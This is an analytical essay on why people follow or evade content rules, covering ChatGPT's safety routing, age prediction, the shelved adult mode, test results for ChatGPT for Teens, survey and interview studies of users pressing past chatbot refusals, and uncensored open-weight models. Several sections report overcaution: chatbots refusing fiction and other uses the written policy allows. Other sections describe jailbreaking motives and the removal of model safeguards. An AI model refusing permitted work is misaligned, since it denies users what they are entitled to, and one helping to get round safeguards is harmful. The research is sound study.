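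Whether such a move is a success depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop abusive posts from reaching a large audience, a smaller and more isolated forum is an improvement even if its members become angrier. If the aim is to prevent a few people from becoming violent, the move may do more harm than good. For rules on eating disorder content, it would help if fewer newcomers joined, but the remaining members might be harder for a doctor or a worried friend to reach.

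On this evidence, a platform that wants people to follow its rules should enforce them in a way that offenders notice. There is reasonable evidence that deleting content with a warning reduces later violations, and that hiding a comment does not. The evidence for explaining removals is weaker because it is correlational, but explanations take little effort and may help people who broke a rule by mistake. They would probably help the TikTok creators less, since those creators already had a theory of the rule and thought the software was misapplying it. The creators would have little reason to stop disguising their words until they saw fewer wrongful removals.

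## ChatGPT's content rules in 2025 and 2026

Many ChatGPT users have complained, as the TikTok creators did, that software mistakes their harmless words for harmful ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. A model is the program that writes the answers, and ChatGPT users can pick one from a menu. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI relaxed the Model Spec to allow written erotica and other sensitive material in appropriate contexts. Over the next year and a half, the company promised adults more freedom and teenagers more protection, and users could compare each promise with what ChatGPT did.

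### Safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon "route" some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working out its answer. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) attributes the change to people turning to ChatGPT "in the most difficult of moments".

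The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Courts have not yet tested many of these claims, but a person in despair may struggle to choose the safest model from a menu.

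On 16 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), which gave the company's internal motto as "Treat our adult users like adults". Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default but should if an adult asked, and that it should also help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. It would do neither for users under 18. Altman acknowledged that freedom, privacy and teenagers' safety conflict, and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI had resolved this.

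Before the end of the month, paying users noticed that a more cautious model was answering some of their messages instead of the one they had picked. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off, and ChatGPT did not make it very clear when it had switched models.

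Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". He wrote that it switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if a user asked. Willison (2025) reproduced his explanation on 28 September.

The routing also made it harder for people who found one model too strict to switch to another within ChatGPT. Users valued being able to choose a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 earlier in 2025, almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI brought it back, but with the routing, picking GPT-4o no longer guaranteed an answer from it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* then announced that GPT-4o would be removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

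### The adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that erotica was only one example of greater freedom for adults. The promise reportedly surprised many OpenAI staff and executives (Futurism, *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*).

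OpenAI first moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode to early 2026. In March it delayed the feature again, saying it wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment first, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

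OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed its planned erotic mode at a briefing in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One of the eight advisers, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

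OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers retrained them on material that included it, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. Some staff asked what erotica had to do with the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web's summary of Financial Times reporting.

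The plan also depended on telling adults from children. According to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million teenage users a week, so that rate would let in about 12 million of them. The number would be smaller if the rate applied only to teenagers who had given a false age, since OpenAI restricts the others automatically. OpenAI said its system met industry standards and no such system would be foolproof.

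### Age prediction

OpenAI acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and promised to treat users as under 18 when in doubt. Its system began running on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have stated. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can restore their access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities.

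TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* soon reported, without giving a number, that some adults, including paying subscribers, were getting the restrictions for teenagers. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

An invented example shows why such complaints are hard to avoid. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system misses 12 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It restricts 88 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. If OpenAI set the system to flag users on weaker evidence, it might miss only four teenagers but wrongly flag 15% of adults. The teenage version would then hold 96 teenagers and 135 adults. Because most users are adults, even a low error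 rate affects many of them, and treating users of uncertain age as teenagers increases that number.

Some of the adults' reluctance was about privacy, as it was with British age checks. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and never passes it to OpenAI. But OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, which is more than the yes or no that TechRadar described in January. Someone may trust OpenAI with intimate conversations and still not want their date of birth attached to them.

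### ChatGPT for Teens

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and restrictions that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to teenagers.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran the same tests on teenage ChatGPT accounts before and after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. It published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*. The table compares some of OpenAI's promises with what the testers found.

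| Promise | Result after the launch |
|---|---|
| Alerts to linked parents in some high-risk situations | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, in conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted up to an hour; two alerts during weeks of broader testing |
| Reminders that steer teenagers away from homework shortcuts | Appeared in 91% of 80 tests, but ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 |
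| No romantic language, encouragement of dependence or suggestion of feelings | Refused romantic and sexual role play, but claimed a favourite colour and told a tester "You don't have to stop talking to me" |
| Reminders to take a break | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Teenage version for anyone who seems to be under 18 | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version for a week, even after testers said they were 13 |

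Psychiatrists and other experts judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT did not give suicidal testers the instructions they asked for. But on 201 prompts that the experts thought called for outside help, the share of answers naming a crisis hotline for teenagers fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. The share that pointed to any hotline, professional or medical service fell less, from 77% to 74%, and the share that suggested talking to a trusted adult, such as a parent or teacher, rose from 87% to 94%.

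OpenAI had reported better progress a year earlier. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut responses falling short of the company's own standards by 65–80%. That work covered the default version for all users, so both reports could be right.

Common Sense Media could not separate the effect of the teenage version from that of any other change to the model between July and September. After seeing a draft, OpenAI explained that alerts work only once a parent's account has been linked to a child's for about three hours. Some accounts in the alert test were newer than that, which weakens the test, but the older ones produced no alerts either. The delay would matter little to a family that linked its accounts months ago, but parents could not have known about it because OpenAI added it to its help pages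 only later.

The result of the age test is harder to excuse. A week may be too short to judge someone's age from patterns of use, but OpenAI had promised to choose the safer version when it lacked information. Although ChatGPT's answers referred to the tester as being 13, OpenAI's system left the account in the adult version. As with the British tick box, a false birth date was enough to avoid the restrictions.

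Fowler (2026) worried in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the marketing would give parents false confidence. Fowler works at the institute that ran the tests, and the institute wants OpenAI to close ChatGPT to under-18s until its protections work. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media similarly told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would not be able to see how little had changed. In Australia, more parents were unaware of their child's social media use after the ban began, and parents who expect an alert from ChatGPT might likewise ask fewer questions.

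### Sorting the complaints

The charge of secrecy over the routing was only partly fair. OpenAI had announced the system nearly four weeks before Turley's explanation. But few people read company announcements, and users would only ask about a switch if they already suspected one. Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" also sounds much broader than "acute distress", the example in the announcement. By mid-October ChatGPT seems to have shown some sign of a switch, since one user on OpenAI's forum mentioned a blue exclamation mark. OpenAI could have answered this complaint without weakening any protection by telling users about each switch as it happened and explaining the reason.

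Users also complained that ChatGPT refused to do things that the written policy allowed. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user said that a scene about a bartender making a banana split had triggered the routing. Another said that old customised versions of ChatGPT still wrote explicit scenes, while new ones blocked a kiss. In a second thread, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, someone designing a game complained that any mention of suicide produced a hotline number. If that person was an adult, this was much the kind of fiction that Altman had said ChatGPT should help with.

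Like the TikTok creators, people who made this complaint objected to overzealous enforcement and did not think the restrictions were for show. The phrase "UI theater" referred only to the menu. One user in the first thread, though, wrote romantic scenes without difficulty. Software that judges risk from wording will treat similar requests differently, which may seem arbitrary to people who see only their own refusals.

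The unkept promise of an adult mode looks more like hypocrisy, because OpenAI stated a principle and then did not act on it. In early March, OpenAI said that other work took priority and that getting the feature right would take more time. It did not mention that its advisers had objected in January, so users had reason to feel that it had left something out. But the delay is poor evidence that the restriction was a sham, because a company that cared only about appearing safe would have had little reason to worry about the children its age checks missed. OpenAI was also protecting its reputation, and the delay could serve that purpose as well as protecting children.

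Common Sense Media's findings describe an ineffective rule. The testers found that OpenAI's systems missed users who said they were in danger or under 18, while adults complained that the systems caught too many harmless users. Making the software more suspicious would catch more of the users it missed but also more harmless ones, whereas making it more accurate would help with both problems.

A few users questioned OpenAI's motives. One wrote that ChatGPT had admitted the restrictions were for control and company guidelines rather than the user's safety. The same person said ChatGPT became apologetic whenever they challenged it, so it may have just been agreeing with them. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence, but it could still persuade the user.

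### What users did

In forum posts, several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and one was "rebuilding elsewhere". Others said they had stopped using ChatGPT for a while, mentioned ways of working around the filter, or kept using it and complained. Many asked for a stricter age check in exchange for fewer restrictions, which suggests that they objected more to how OpenAI treated adults than to protecting children. The promise of an adult mode in December encouraged some users and may have kept a few paying while they waited. One correctly guessed that it would be delayed until the following year.

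These threads show that such people exist but not how common they are. People rarely join a thread about restrictions to say they haven't noticed any, and those who announce they are leaving may come back. The petition has the same problem, and it was about losing GPT-4o rather than content rules. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, and the petition got about six signatures for every million of them. That doesn't prove that few people cared, because most users would never have heard of the petition.

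The total number of users also does not show how many people left over the restrictions. If a million left for that reason while ten million joined for other reasons, ChatGPT would still grow by nine million. Nolan cites research by the investment firm Ark Invest that found rapid growth in AI platforms for adult content, so people who wanted erotica had other services to choose from. But the research covers the year before these disputes and does not show where the customers came from.

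Common Sense Media's testers were adults following a plan, so their results show what a teenager could do, but not how many teenagers do it. The test results, forums, petition and press reports contain no count of how many users left, proved their age or got around the restrictions.

OpenAI could estimate some of this from its own records. Age prediction reached the European Union some weeks later than other places, so OpenAI could compare cancellations there and elsewhere during those weeks. A before-and-after comparison would be less reliable, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o less than a month after age prediction began. OpenAI could also compare people whose estimated age was just low enough to put them in the teenage version with people who narrowly avoided it, much as researchers did with Facebook comments. It would be hard to know which of them were adults, though, because the adults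 OpenAI most needs to count are those who refuse to send a selfie.

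## Who gets round chatbot restrictions, and why

A survey of British adults gives a rough idea of how common it was to get round chatbot restrictions before the disputes over ChatGPT's rules. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked regular users whether they had ever tried to get something a chatbot had refused to give them. Researchers call this jailbreaking, a term that also covers trying to get a model to produce something it was built to refuse.

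In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these weekly users gave usable answers to the main survey. Among those respondents, 93% used ChatGPT.

### Pressing on after a refusal

Of the 834 people who said whether a chatbot had ever refused them something, 351 (42%) said one had. Of these, 231 then tried to get it anyway, about half of them more than once. Another 107 did not try, and 13 gave neither answer.

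| The 231 people who pressed on, as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All 906 weekly users | 25% |
| The 834 who said whether a chatbot had refused them | 28% |
| The 351 who had met a refusal | 66% |

Grosse and Ebert emphasise the two lower figures. The 66% is a better measure of how people react to a restriction, because people who have never been refused have had nothing to get round.

People may challenge fewer than two in three refusals, since someone who accepted nineteen and challenged the twentieth counts as having pressed on. The 351 may also be unusual, because people who often ask for borderline things will meet more refusals and may be more willing to argue.

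If 28% of weekly users had tried to get round chatbot restrictions, and 36% of British adults were weekly users, then about one in ten British adults had tried by mid-2024. This estimate leaves out people who used chatbots less often. It also relies on people who take online surveys for money, who may be more comfortable with technology than most.

The survey defined jailbreaking broadly, as trying to make a chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first", which covers both an elaborate trick and simply asking again. It did not ask whether the attempt worked. Some of the refusals may have been unrelated to safety, because 47 people said they had noticed the refusal through an error message.

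Most people in the traffic-light experiment followed a pointless rule, whereas most people here did not accept a refusal. This may be because the traffic-light participants had read an explicit instruction to wait, while a chatbot user may not know which rule lies behind a refusal, or whether there is one. If the chatbot has misread a question, a user who clarifies it is correcting a mistake rather than getting round a restriction.

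### Men, women and skilled users

Men in the sample were twice as likely as women to have pressed on (32% compared with 16%). People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have done so, but there was no clear difference by age.

Grosse and Ebert then put these characteristics and several others into one regression, which estimates what each contributes when the others stay the same. None predicted who would press on, perhaps partly because some of them overlap. For example, people who are good with chatbots tend to be good with technology in general, which makes it hard to separate the two.

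A twofold difference between men and women is still hard to dismiss. Men may have met more refusals, since more of them used chatbots in their free time for entertainment or out of curiosity. Either way, the 231 were not just a small group of young experts.

### The reasons people could choose

Grosse and Ebert asked 231 people why they had pressed on, and let them choose more than one reason. Of these, 56% wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits were, 52% did it for fun, and 52% wanted the information.

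None of the survey's listed answers mentioned distrust of the rules, so it can't show how many people thought the restrictions were unfair or for show. Two people wrote in their own reasons under "other". One was writing a book with a gory scene. The second said the chatbot had misunderstood and "I was doing nothing wrong".

Two people is very few, but respondents rarely write in an answer when one on the list is nearly right. The list also affected the results. The first draft had only two reasons. Grosse and Ebert added testing boundaries because people who tried out the questionnaire suggested it, and it narrowly became the most common answer. An option such as "I thought the refusal was pointless" might have been popular too.

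The answers also group together people with very different views of the rules. Suppose three adults each ask a chatbot to write a murder scene, and it refuses. One thinks chatbots should write whatever fiction an adult wants. Another agrees that chatbots should refuse to help with real violence, but thinks this one mistook fiction for a real plan. The third has no opinion about the rule and wants to see if they can get past it.

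The first person rejects the rule, the second thinks it misfired, and the third treats it as a puzzle. Only the first two question the rule's legitimacy, because they dispute whether the company should have such a rule or whether it applies the rule fairly. Yet all three could truthfully say they kept going for fun.

A later survey could separate them by asking whether a chatbot should ever refuse such a request, and whether it was right to refuse theirs. It would still miss most people who wanted to do harm, since they have good reason not to admit it to a researcher.

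### People who treat it as a puzzle

Nearly half of those who pressed on (111 of 231) did not say they wanted the information. Most were presumably playing or testing limits, although some may have wanted a story or joke the chatbot had refused to write.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 enthusiasts in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

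Most of the people who got round the restrictions did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were curious about what the models could do, and one described spending an hour or two on an experiment they had not meant to start. They also enjoyed having an audience, shared results and built on each other's ideas. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. A few had professional reasons, such as wanting a company to hire them to do the same thing.

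Reactance is harder to find in these interviews. The researchers' list of motives includes challenge and limit-testing, but not a dislike of being told no. "Censorship" and "unwanted safety" came up, but the researchers left them uncategorised. Some interviewees may have felt reactance and called it fun, since defying a restriction can be enjoyable.

For someone who enjoys the puzzle, the effort (c in the illustrative model) is also part of the benefit (b), so a stronger barrier could make the attempt more attractive. It would probably still make casual players give up sooner.

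Many interviewees also thought they were doing a public service. They worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted people to stop believing that AI companies had their systems under control, because "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

This person seems to have thought the restrictions were ineffective and the companies' assurances misleading, and broke the restrictions to prove it. But their aim was to get people to take the danger more seriously. A company that looked only at its logs could not tell this person from someone who thought safety rules were a waste of time.

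The interviewees are a poor guide to ordinary users. They were among the keenest people in a very small scene, which one of them estimated at about a dozen active people on Twitter. They had agreed to talk to researchers, who defined the activity as non-malicious. ChatGPT was also new then, and some of the fun may have worn off since.

### People who think the rule misfired

In a survey of 95 people reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% said a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. In Grosse and Ebert's earlier survey, 42% had met a refusal of any kind, but the later sample is too small, and the two surveys too different, to show that refusals have become more common. The 66.3% figure also does not show how many people kept trying after they were refused.

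People's feelings about a refusal are weak evidence of whether it was a mistake, though those who think it was may be right. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) varied how a chatbot responded and what the user intended. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals. People may therefore dislike a blunt refusal almost as much when the request was malicious as when it was innocent.

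People can also dislike a refusal that isn't based on a rule. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a chatbot's correct and false answers to general questions on subjects such as health and law. In most versions of the experiment, the chatbot also declined to answer some questions, and when it gave a reason, it said it had found too little information or conflicting information.

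Participants were less satisfied with these refusals than with the false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. No one had forbidden them anything or suspected them of bad intentions. So some of the anger at safety refusals is probably disappointment at not getting an answer. A company that took all of that anger as opposition to its rules would overestimate how many people reject them.

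People can think a rule was misapplied and still support it, like the ChatGPT users who asked for stricter age checks. The survey respondent who was "doing nothing wrong" may also have been happy for the chatbot to refuse people who were doing something wrong.

### People who reject the rule

The clearest objections to a rule itself come from users of Character.AI, a service where people create characters and chat with them. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues analysed 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums that these users visited. Character.AI had tightened its filters on sexual content over the previous few years, presumably because many of its users were under 18.

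Some users wanted the explicit role play that the filters were there to prevent, so a perfect filter would have been worse for them than one that made mistakes. Some asked other users how to get round the filters, and people who showed that they had done so received praise. A smaller group complained instead that characters turned sexual when nobody wanted them to, which some found distressing.

Not everyone who complained about the filters rejected the ban on explicit sex. One user objected that the filter had started to block kissing and cuddling, and someone like that might accept the ban but think the software was too sensitive. Others may have objected to both the ban and the filter's sensitivity.

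Users also called the filters inconsistent. One pointed out that characters could still make degrading remarks about people's gender or abilities. This complaint is close to saying that the restriction is for show, because a company that wanted to protect users from harm might be expected to block those remarks too. But Character.AI's software may have been better at detecting sexual content than insults.

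These posts can't show how common each view was among Character.AI's more than 20 million users, or reliably show which posters were adults. Age matters because a 30-year-old has a stronger case than a 14-year-old for fewer restrictions on romantic fiction. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it intended to ban under-18s.

Some of the enthusiasts also rejected particular rules. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, the 2025 journal version of the interview study, one interviewee accepted that stopping models from saying offensive things was commercially important but doubted that it mattered much otherwise. Another thought a rude reply was "not a big deal" if only the person who had provoked it saw it, but objected to bots that insulted other people.

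Interviewees took other dangers seriously, including misinformation and automated hacking. Nadler's experiments suggest that one unjust law can lower respect for other laws, but these people seem to have judged each restriction separately. They knew much more about the risks than most users do, though. Someone who has seen only a chatbot's sillier refusals may find it harder to believe that its other refusals have a purpose.

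### Leaving for open-weight models

People who are tired of refusals can also switch to an open-weight model, which is one whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the major open-weight models still refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. But other people remove these safeguards and publish the altered versions, often labelled "uncensored". When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company can close their account or change the rules.

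Switching to an open-weight model used to mean accepting a much weaker model than the best commercial ones, but the gap is now small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of AI capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

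Most people who leave would give up more than three months of progress. The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so people who run a model at home usually have to use a smaller, weaker one. Removing a model's safeguards may also affect its other abilities. Raschka's figures don't include any such effect, because they are for the models as their developers released them.

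Researchers have counted uncensored models, but not the people who switch to them because of refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because one person can download many models, or the same model many times, and automated systems download them too.

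*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by 10a Labs, gives a lower figure of 3,471, but it counts only original models, so the difference does not mean uncensored models have become rarer. The report also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models. It classed 25%, about 410, as explicitly malicious, though the rest were not necessarily harmless. These figures do not show how many people used each application, or whether its developer had ever tried a restricted model.

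*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) looked at why people choose open models, using posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Some wanted uncensored models for horror stories or erotic role play. Others wanted privacy, control over their data, offline access, or lower costs. One member calculated that a large job had cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for an open model is therefore not necessarily reacting to refusals.

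Many had probably not stopped using commercial chatbots. Members complained that open models were generally less capable and harder to use, and they still usually chose commercial ones when they wanted to work efficiently. Someone might use a commercial chatbot for work and an uncensored model for horror fiction, and would still appear in the company's figures as a customer.

This kind of partial departure could matter most for people who think a rule blocked something it shouldn't have. A novelist who switches models because a chatbot keeps refusing to write murder scenes may end up with one that accepts almost any request, including those the novelist thinks any chatbot should refuse.

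## What would make AI usage policies more likely to be followed

AI companies cannot stop people from moving to open-weight models, but they can change how they write, explain and enforce their own rules.

### How a usage policy works

A usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a company's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban weapons development, fraud, academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, bans many of the same things, as well as erotic chats. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and older, and allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

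Most people probably encounter these rules only when a chatbot refuses a request. Developers train models to refuse some requests and also run separate filters that can block an answer while the model is producing it. Neither method matches the written policy exactly. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

All three companies also ban bypassing their safeguards. A novelist whose murder scene triggers a mistaken refusal has done nothing wrong, but may break this rule by trying to get around the refusal. About two-thirds of the British chatbot users who had been refused said they had pressed on, so a strict reading of the ban would apply to many people, including some who were only correcting a misunderstanding.

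Companies can also act against a user's account. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit or end their access. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, the company uses software and human reviewers to look for misuse and notifies people when it confirms a violation. It may also restrict repeat offenders' use of its AI products or their whole Google account, and losing that account would be a much heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot.

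AI companies publish their rules but disclose much less about how they apply them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. All 13 said which uses they prohibit. Five questions covered usage policies, including how companies enforce them and how often. On those five, Anthropic scored 100%, Google 80% and OpenAI 60%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with a bad system could get full marks by describing it clearly. The 2025 index also dropped its questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, both of which matter a great deal for procedural justice. One of the replacement questions is about enforcement statistics.

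Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 AI providers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It found that companies report child sexual abuse material but that nobody outside them knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Without figures on other misuse, the public cannot tell whether a rule against it is working.

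Companies could try at least six ways to get more people to follow their AI usage policies. Hardly any studies have tested how these affect what chatbot users do, so most of the evidence comes from other settings or from what people say they feel.

### Enforce a rule or drop it

A company can stop an unenforced rule from discrediting the rules listed beside it by either applying it or deleting it.

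OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty is a candidate for one or the other. When Common Sense Media tested teenage accounts, ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 tests. Some help with homework is honest, but a student who gets finished answers every time has little reason to think OpenAI is serious about the ban. Anthropic forbids people to submit AI-assisted work without permission or attribution, but it can rarely see when they do, because students hand in their essays elsewhere.

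Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, after users complained that the ban got in the way of legitimate research and writing. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the company also reworded its rules on law enforcement because a list of exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. The new wording did not change the substance of those rules.

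Relaxing a rule reduces violations by definition, so fewer violations of the political rules would not show that users respected them more. The evidence for enforcement is better, since deleting Facebook comments and warning the commenters reduced later violations. But in the traffic-light experiment, a small risk of punishment barely changed behaviour, so an occasional ban that few people hear about may achieve little.

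Dropping unenforced rules also has drawbacks. Most people in that experiment obeyed a pointless rule even though there was no penalty for breaking it, and some students may likewise avoid cheating partly because the rules forbid it. Deleting the ban could look like permission, and it would remove a clear ground for closing the account of a business that sells essays. A company could instead keep the rule and say openly that it is relying on users to follow it.

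### Hold the maker to the rule

Critics can call the ban on training competing models hypocritical, because AI developers built their own models partly from other people's work, often without asking.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train a model intended as a substitute for its own. Customers may not put ChatGPT's answers into a rival's training data or use ChatGPT to grade or rank a rival's answers for training. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this wording as a clarification of existing restrictions. Anthropic bans training on its models' outputs without its permission.

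Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. Developers disclose little about where their training data come from. Of the index's 12 questions about acquiring data, OpenAI gave enough information on one, Anthropic on three and Google on four. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing more.

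One reply to the charge is that the law treats the two cases differently. The judge in the Bartz case ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. On this view, a developer may legally train on books it has bought, while a customer who trains a rival model on ChatGPT's answers breaks a contract they agreed to, though authors can answer that nobody offered them a contract.

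OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities "without carrying those safeguards over". That danger is real, but the ban depends more on competition than on danger. It applies to a rival with excellent safeguards but not to a careless developer whose model doesn't compete with OpenAI's. People therefore have grounds to suspect that the ban also protects OpenAI's business, and OpenAI would be more believable if it gave both reasons.

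Anthropic has kept to other rules despite the consequences. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk in February after Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the company had wanted those limits only for appearance, it would have had a strong incentive to give them up.

It is unclear how much this kind of consistency affects users. In the studies of hypocritical managers and the Cummings affair, hypocrisy worsened people's opinions much more clearly than it changed their behaviour. The developers most tempted to train a rival model also stand to make a lot of money from it, and few are likely to hold back because OpenAI has behaved well.

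AI companies also need some exemptions from their own rules, because they have to attack their safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case. These arrangements resemble Facebook's cross-check lists, except that both companies announce them in their policies. OpenAI also names the factors it considers, such as the proposed use and the partner's safeguards. If it published the number and type of exceptions as well, outsiders could judge whether they served the purpose of the rules or just benefited important customers.

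### Give reasons

Explaining a rule may persuade people that it is worth following. They also learn what the rule is for, so they can tell when a refusal is a mistake.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model that understands why a rule exists should better handle requests that nobody foresaw, such as a gory scene in a serious novel.

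But the constitution gives those reasons to the model, and most users will never read it. They benefit only if Claude makes fewer mistakes or explains its refusals well.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons AI models give for refusing requests. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which refused 77% of the time. In 70% of those refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the company's rules. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave none in 92%.

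So most models do offer reasons, but the reason is often a judgement of the request. That may be fair when somebody asks how to hurt a neighbour, but someone who gets the same reply to an innocent question is accused as well as refused. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also nearly stopped apologising, from more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 to 4% or fewer by early 2026. Li and colleagues analysed only the wording, so their study does not show whether users mind.

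Other research modestly supports giving explanations. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated refusals with a reason above those without one, particularly for openness, and Reddit users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have another removed. But a reason that implies distrust can do harm, as Mooijman and colleagues found with penalties presented as deterrents.

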